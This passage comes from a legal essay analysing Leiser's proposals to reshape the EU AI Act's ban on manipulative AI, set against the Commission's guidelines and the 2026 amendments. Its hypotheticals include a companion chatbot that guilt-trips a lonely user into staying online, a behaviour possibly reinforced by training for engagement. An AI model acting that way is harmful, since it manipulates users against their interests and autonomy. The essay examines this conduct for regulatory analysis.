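Brenncke's theory also implies that the airline exploited only 300 of the 400 buyers. In this theory, a trader exploits a consumer by gaining from one of their characteristics, here a bias, in a way that violates a standard the law protects. The bias has to cause the gain, and the other 100 would have bought the insurance anyway. To claim that the airline wronged all 400, one would need something more like Sunstein's definition, under which the airline did not respect any buyer's capacity to choose, regardless of what the buyer then did.

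Under Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive, all 400 can reclaim their €12 because the box was pre-ticked, so courts don't have to work out who wanted the insurance.

Brenncke argues that EU rules on exploiting biases protect autonomy, rather than market efficiency, a fair bargain or dignity. Exploitation still requires harm, but a loss of autonomy is enough. A sweatshop worker may be better off than an unemployed person but worse off than someone on a fair wage. Similarly, a consumer may lose no money but still be worse off than someone who chose freely. Lawmakers consider financial loss and other harms afterwards, when they weigh the exploitation against the trader's freedom and any benefit to the consumer.

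This would justify listing "reduced autonomy" as a harm alongside anxiety and financial loss, as Leiser does. But if reduced autonomy is a harm in its own right, a victim should not have to prove anxiety as well. The AI Act requires "significant harm" but doesn't make clear whether a loss of autonomy would be enough.

### Proving psychological harm

Distress, addiction and compulsive use are more familiar kinds of injury, but a law against causing them has to define them. Leiser points out that medicine, psychiatry, psychology and law have no shared definition of psychological harm. The article does not provide one, and its list of possible harms ranges from impatience to addiction.

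Setting a threshold is just as difficult. A courier who opens a delivery app 60 times a day may be well, while someone who opens a betting app ten times a day, after repeatedly resolving to stop, may be in serious trouble. A limit based on frequency would identify the courier rather than the gambler. Basing it on loss of control would identify the gambler, but that requires evidence of the gambler's resolutions, which the company's usage records are unlikely to contain. Courts might find it easiest to ask for a medical diagnosis, though this would exclude people who are miserable but not ill.

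Leiser also expects proving causation to be "arduous". He describes conditioning as a process in which small, barely noticeable rewards gradually add up to new habits, and he notes that systems often combine several techniques. Leiser doesn't say so, but an investigator will struggle to trace a changed habit to any one technique.

Suppose a video app introduces autoplay in January, endless scrolling in March and irregular rewards in May. One user watched for 40 minutes a day the December before, lost a job in April, and watches for 90 minutes a day the following December. Comparing the two Decembers cannot show how much of the increase came from the app and how much from losing the job. Now suppose the company kept a random tenth of its users on the old version, and they average 60 minutes a day while everyone else averages 90. The three features together then add an average of 30 minutes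 a day. To measure the effect of each feature and how it interacts with the others, the company would need to test eight versions of the app, one for each combination of features turned on or off.

Companies can run such experiments. In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, and Sunstein reports that people who saw fewer negative posts went on to write fewer themselves. Regulators are in a weaker position because, as Leiser and Santos note, when a site treats two people differently, outsiders cannot reliably tell personalisation from routine testing or chance. Access to a company's own experiments would help a great deal, but it would not be enough to establish psychological harm. Facebook measured the words people posted and the video app measured minutes, so someone would also have to find out how the users were feeling.

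Slow change creates a problem for claims about autonomy too. Someone who has come to love the video app may sincerely endorse every evening spent on it, even if the company cultivated that taste. A better test may be whether they would still endorse the taste after learning how they acquired it. Someone who came to like opera because friends kept taking them usually would still endorse it.

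## How would Leiser change the AI Act's ban on manipulation?

A feed that slowly changes someone's tastes does so through code the user never sees. Leiser argues that the EU's main law on platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), does not reach this code, and in his 2024 article he looks to the AI Act instead. Article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through the way they design, organise or operate their interfaces. An online platform is, roughly, a service that publishes what its users supply, such as a social network or a marketplace, so Article 25 does not apply to an airline selling its own insurance. Nor does it apply to practices that the UCPD or data protection law already covers. Leiser compares it to a rule that covers a homeowner's paint and curtains but not whether the house is sound.

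Article 25 may cover more than this suggests. A platform that responds slowly when someone clicks "opt out" is arguably operating its interface manipulatively, even if the underlying code causes the delay. But a court might disagree, and many companies that offer chatbots are not platforms. The AI Act applies to the AI system itself, whoever provides it.

### What the Act bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act began as a ban on subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how lawmakers widened it to include manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and unintended distortion of behaviour. The summary of Leiser's article in The Regulatory Review gives the older version, which makes the ban look narrower than it is.

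Leiser divides the final text into six conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The techniques either aim to change how a person or group behaves in a material way, or do so in practice.
4. The distortion appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision.
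5. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
6. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

Leiser worked from a leaked draft that has "likely" in the last condition, where the enacted text has "reasonably likely". The extra word matters because the European Commission links "reasonably likely" to whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and took appropriate steps to prevent it. It does so in its 2025 guidance on the bans, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which does not bind the courts.

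Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The system must again have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. It does not have to impair people's ability to make an informed decision because, according to the Commission, the people this paragraph protects are already less able to make one.

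### Leiser's version

Leiser mainly objects that the ban is too vague to enforce. The ban does not make clear where influence passes "beyond consciousness", and an authority would have to show both that it did and that harm followed. He therefore asks courts to read the two paragraphs as if lawmakers had worded them differently. The table compares his version of (1)(a) with the enacted one.

| Element | Enacted text | Leiser's version |
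|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Influence "at a subconscious level" |
| Effect on the person | Less able to make an informed decision, and so decides differently | Behaviour substantially altered |
| Kind of harm | Significant harm | Physical or psychological harm |
| Likelihood of harm | Caused or reasonably likely | Likely or merely possible |

His version of (1)(b) protects groups with any "distinct attributes". It expressly covers strategies that exploit suggestibility, cognitive biases or other psychological characteristics.

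Leiser also wants the Act to define several terms. Subliminal techniques would be any attempts at influence that bypass conscious awareness. Manipulative techniques would include design choices meant to alter behaviour covertly, and deception would cover systems that misrepresent what they do or how well they do it. An informed decision would require "a complete understanding of all relevant information, outcomes, and alternatives", without distortion by AI. A separate provision would deal with systems designed to change people's preferences over time in ways that could cause harm.

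Most of these ideas also appear in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), by Matija Franklin, Philip Moreira Tomei and Rebecca Gorman. They also define the three kinds of technique, and would protect a person's whole psychological profile and extend the ban from distorted behaviour to distorted preferences. They consider a decision informed if the person understands it and how the AI is influencing them, has accurate information and is free from manipulation. This is less demanding than Leiser's definition, since someone can understand a choice without knowing every alternative.

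Courts could adopt only part of Leiser's version. They can decide what "beyond a person's consciousness" means, but they cannot ignore "significant" or strike out "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". Those changes would need new legislation. The Commission also thinks authorities should interpret Article 5 narrowly, because a breach carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

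Leiser may have dropped "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" by mistake. He includes those techniques in his six conditions and asks for definitions of them, but elsewhere in the article he treats the ban as if it covered only subliminal influence.

### A sound nobody can hear

In Leiser's example, an AI system plays an inaudible sound to a bored user. Suppose the sound makes the user stay five minutes longer every evening.

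The sound clearly counts as a subliminal technique, because the European Commission's examples include sounds too quiet to hear and images that flash by too quickly to register. The Commission also answers much of Leiser's question about consciousness. Under its interpretation, a technique can be subliminal if people are unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects on them. This could include a deliberate delay that a user notices but mistakes for a slow connection.

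Another of the Commission's examples is "temporal manipulation", which alters users' sense of time and causes "impatience and dependence". Leiser's table of techniques has an entry with the same name and the same two effects. The Commission's drafters may have read his article, or both may have used a common source.

The harder condition to meet is significant harm. Losing five minutes, even every evening, is not significant. A million users would together lose more than 83,000 hours a night, but this total would not be enough either. The Commission considers how many people a practice affects, but it also expects the effects on individuals to be significant. The case would be much stronger if the sound kept some users awake until two in the morning for months, since the Commission counts cumulative and long-lasting effects.

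Under Leiser's version, the harm need only be possible and need not be significant. The ban would probably apply because some users might lose sleep, provided that five minutes is a substantial change in behaviour. Neither version helps if the sound does nothing, which is a real possibility because the evidence for subliminal influence is weak.

As the Commission notes, EU law on audiovisual media already strictly bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications. Lawmakers could deal with the sound more simply by extending that ban to apps, so that nobody would have to measure the harm from a practice with few legitimate uses. They would need an exception for people who agree to such techniques. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses them to help people learn a language, with their informed consent.

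### A chatbot that pleads

Suppose someone uses a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner. One night she types that she is going to bed. The chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her and begs her not to go, and she stays for another half hour.

She reads every word of the plea, so nothing is hidden. The enacted text can still cover it, because manipulative techniques are a separate ground for the ban. The Commission, relying on the Act's recitals, includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist. The plea might also be deceptive if it misleads her about what will happen when she logs off.

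Perhaps nobody at the company decided that the chatbot should plead. The developers may have trained it to keep conversations going, and the training reinforced pleading because it worked. The Commission accepts that a system can use manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for instance because its training data contain many examples of manipulation. Behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. A company that knew about the pleading and left it in place because users stayed longer would struggle to rely on that exception.

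As with the sound, much depends on harm. The Commission contrasts two companion apps. One makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to significant harm, including suicidal behaviour. The other is human-like and engaging, but falls outside the ban because it avoids manipulation likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A single half hour is more like the second example. If the user gives up seeing her friends because the chatbot objects whenever she leaves, her case looks more like the first.

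The user's loneliness would not bring her under (1)(b), because the Commission considers loneliness something anyone can experience rather than a specific social or economic situation. It adds that (1)(a) may apply when a system exploits loneliness. A child would have stronger protection. The Commission warns that human-like systems can exploit children's vulnerabilities by fostering unhealthy attachment, and it considers some risks acceptable for adults but not for children.

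Leiser's version of (1)(a) might miss this chatbot, because the user is conscious of the plea. He could reply that she does not realise why it works on her, but that is true of much ordinary persuasion, including a friend's request to stay for another drink. His version of (1)(b) handles loneliness better, since loneliness could count as a psychological characteristic that makes people easier to manipulate. But it covers only systems "purposefully designed" to exploit such characteristics. If the chatbot learned to plead without anyone designing it to, the company would have a good defence that the enacted text does not give it.

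### Changing what people want

Leiser's proposal on preferences has a similar weakness. He is right that a ban on distorted decisions fits gradual influence badly, because there may be no single moment when the user decides anything. But his provision would apply to systems "designed to alter human preferences". A video app trained only to maximise viewing time could change people's tastes as a side effect, and its developers could truthfully say they had not designed it to do that. The enacted ban covers distorting effects as well as objectives.

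The Commission also partly covers gradual change. It includes influence on how people form values and opinions, recognises that psychological harm can build up over time, and accepts that the ban can apply before an addiction develops. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the part about values and opinions "highly subjective" and expects it to be difficult to apply. An authority would have to distinguish a taste that the app distorted from one that the user acquired there, which is as hard under Leiser's proposal as under the guidelines.

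### Must an informed user know everything?

Leiser's definition of an informed decision brings back the figure he rejected in 2016, the dot that can gather all the information it needs. Suppose a phone company sells 40 contracts, and a customer has looked at five of them. She wants the one that costs €15 a month, but the company's chatbot falsely tells her that this contract is no longer available, so she takes one at €25. She never had a complete understanding of the alternatives, so on Leiser's definition she could not have made an informed decision even if the chatbot had told the truth. The company might then argue that the chatbot did not impair her ability to make one.

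Leiser presumably doesn't intend that perverse result. On a more charitable reading, complete understanding is an ideal, and the lie impairs the customer's decision by moving her further from it. But then the ideal adds little to the other half of Leiser's definition, which excludes distortions introduced by AI. A court can compare the customer's choice with the one she would have made without the lie, and the difference is €10 a month. It doesn't need to imagine a customer who has studied all 40 contracts.

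The Commission still sets a demanding definition, expecting people to understand the relevant information, including their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Few users understand the last of these well. But the Commission leaves out the word "complete", and it asks whether the technique substantially reduced someone's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. This is the kind of comparison the phone example needs.

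It also relaxes the benchmark. An authority normally considers the average person in the group the system targets, much as it would under the UCPD. Where that is difficult or ineffective, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised, it may consider the individual affected instead. This option addresses Leiser's complaint about the imaginary rational user better than his own definition does. If a chatbot has learned that one person gives in to guilt, the authority does not have to ask whether an average user would have resisted.

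### Would it ban advertising?

Advertising often works in ways that people don't notice. Suppose an AI system chooses the music for a beer advertisement, and the music makes viewers want a drink without their noticing its effect. Under Leiser's version of (1)(a), this is influence at a subconscious level, and beer has the potential to cause physical harm. The only remaining question is whether the music alters behaviour "substantially". A court might well say that one extra beer is not substantial, but the legality of much ordinary advertising would depend on that word.

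The enacted text has less of this problem because it requires a reasonable likelihood of significant harm. The Act's recitals also state that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Leiser's version has no such safeguard. The easiest fix would be to replace his words about potential harm with the Act's "reasonably likely".

Leiser has a better point about advertisements that use biometric data, such as facial expressions. He worries that they might escape the ban if "subliminal" means imperceptible, because people can see them. The Commission agrees that some of these advertisements are manipulative. Its example is a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. But someone who overpays by €20 has not suffered significant harm, so the AI Act's ban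 would probably not apply. The UCPD might apply, because consumer law does not require significant harm, as the Commission points out.

### The ban since 2024

Article 5 has applied since February 2025. Authorities could not impose fines for breaching it until 2 August that year, as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* explains.

Lawmakers amended the article in 2026 but did not adopt Leiser's changes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left points (1)(a) and (1)(b) as they were and added two bans, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

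The new bans show another way to draft a prohibition. They describe the forbidden output in detail and do not require an authority to prove significant harm in each case. A provider is liable if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for companion chatbots that put pressure on users who try to leave. The rule would cover far less than Leiser wants, but an authority could test for the behaviour by trying to end a few hundred conversations with the chatbot.

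The 2026 regulation also changed who enforces the Act. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would normally oversee a companion app from a company that trains its own general-purpose model, while a national authority would usually still oversee one from a start-up that licenses somebody else's model.

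This could help with Leiser's worry about evidence that isn't visible in the interface. The AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, make them keep relevant data, and examine records on their premises. If the companion app's developers had tested versions with and without the pleading, officials could ask to see how much longer users stayed and whether any of them had complained that they could not stop.
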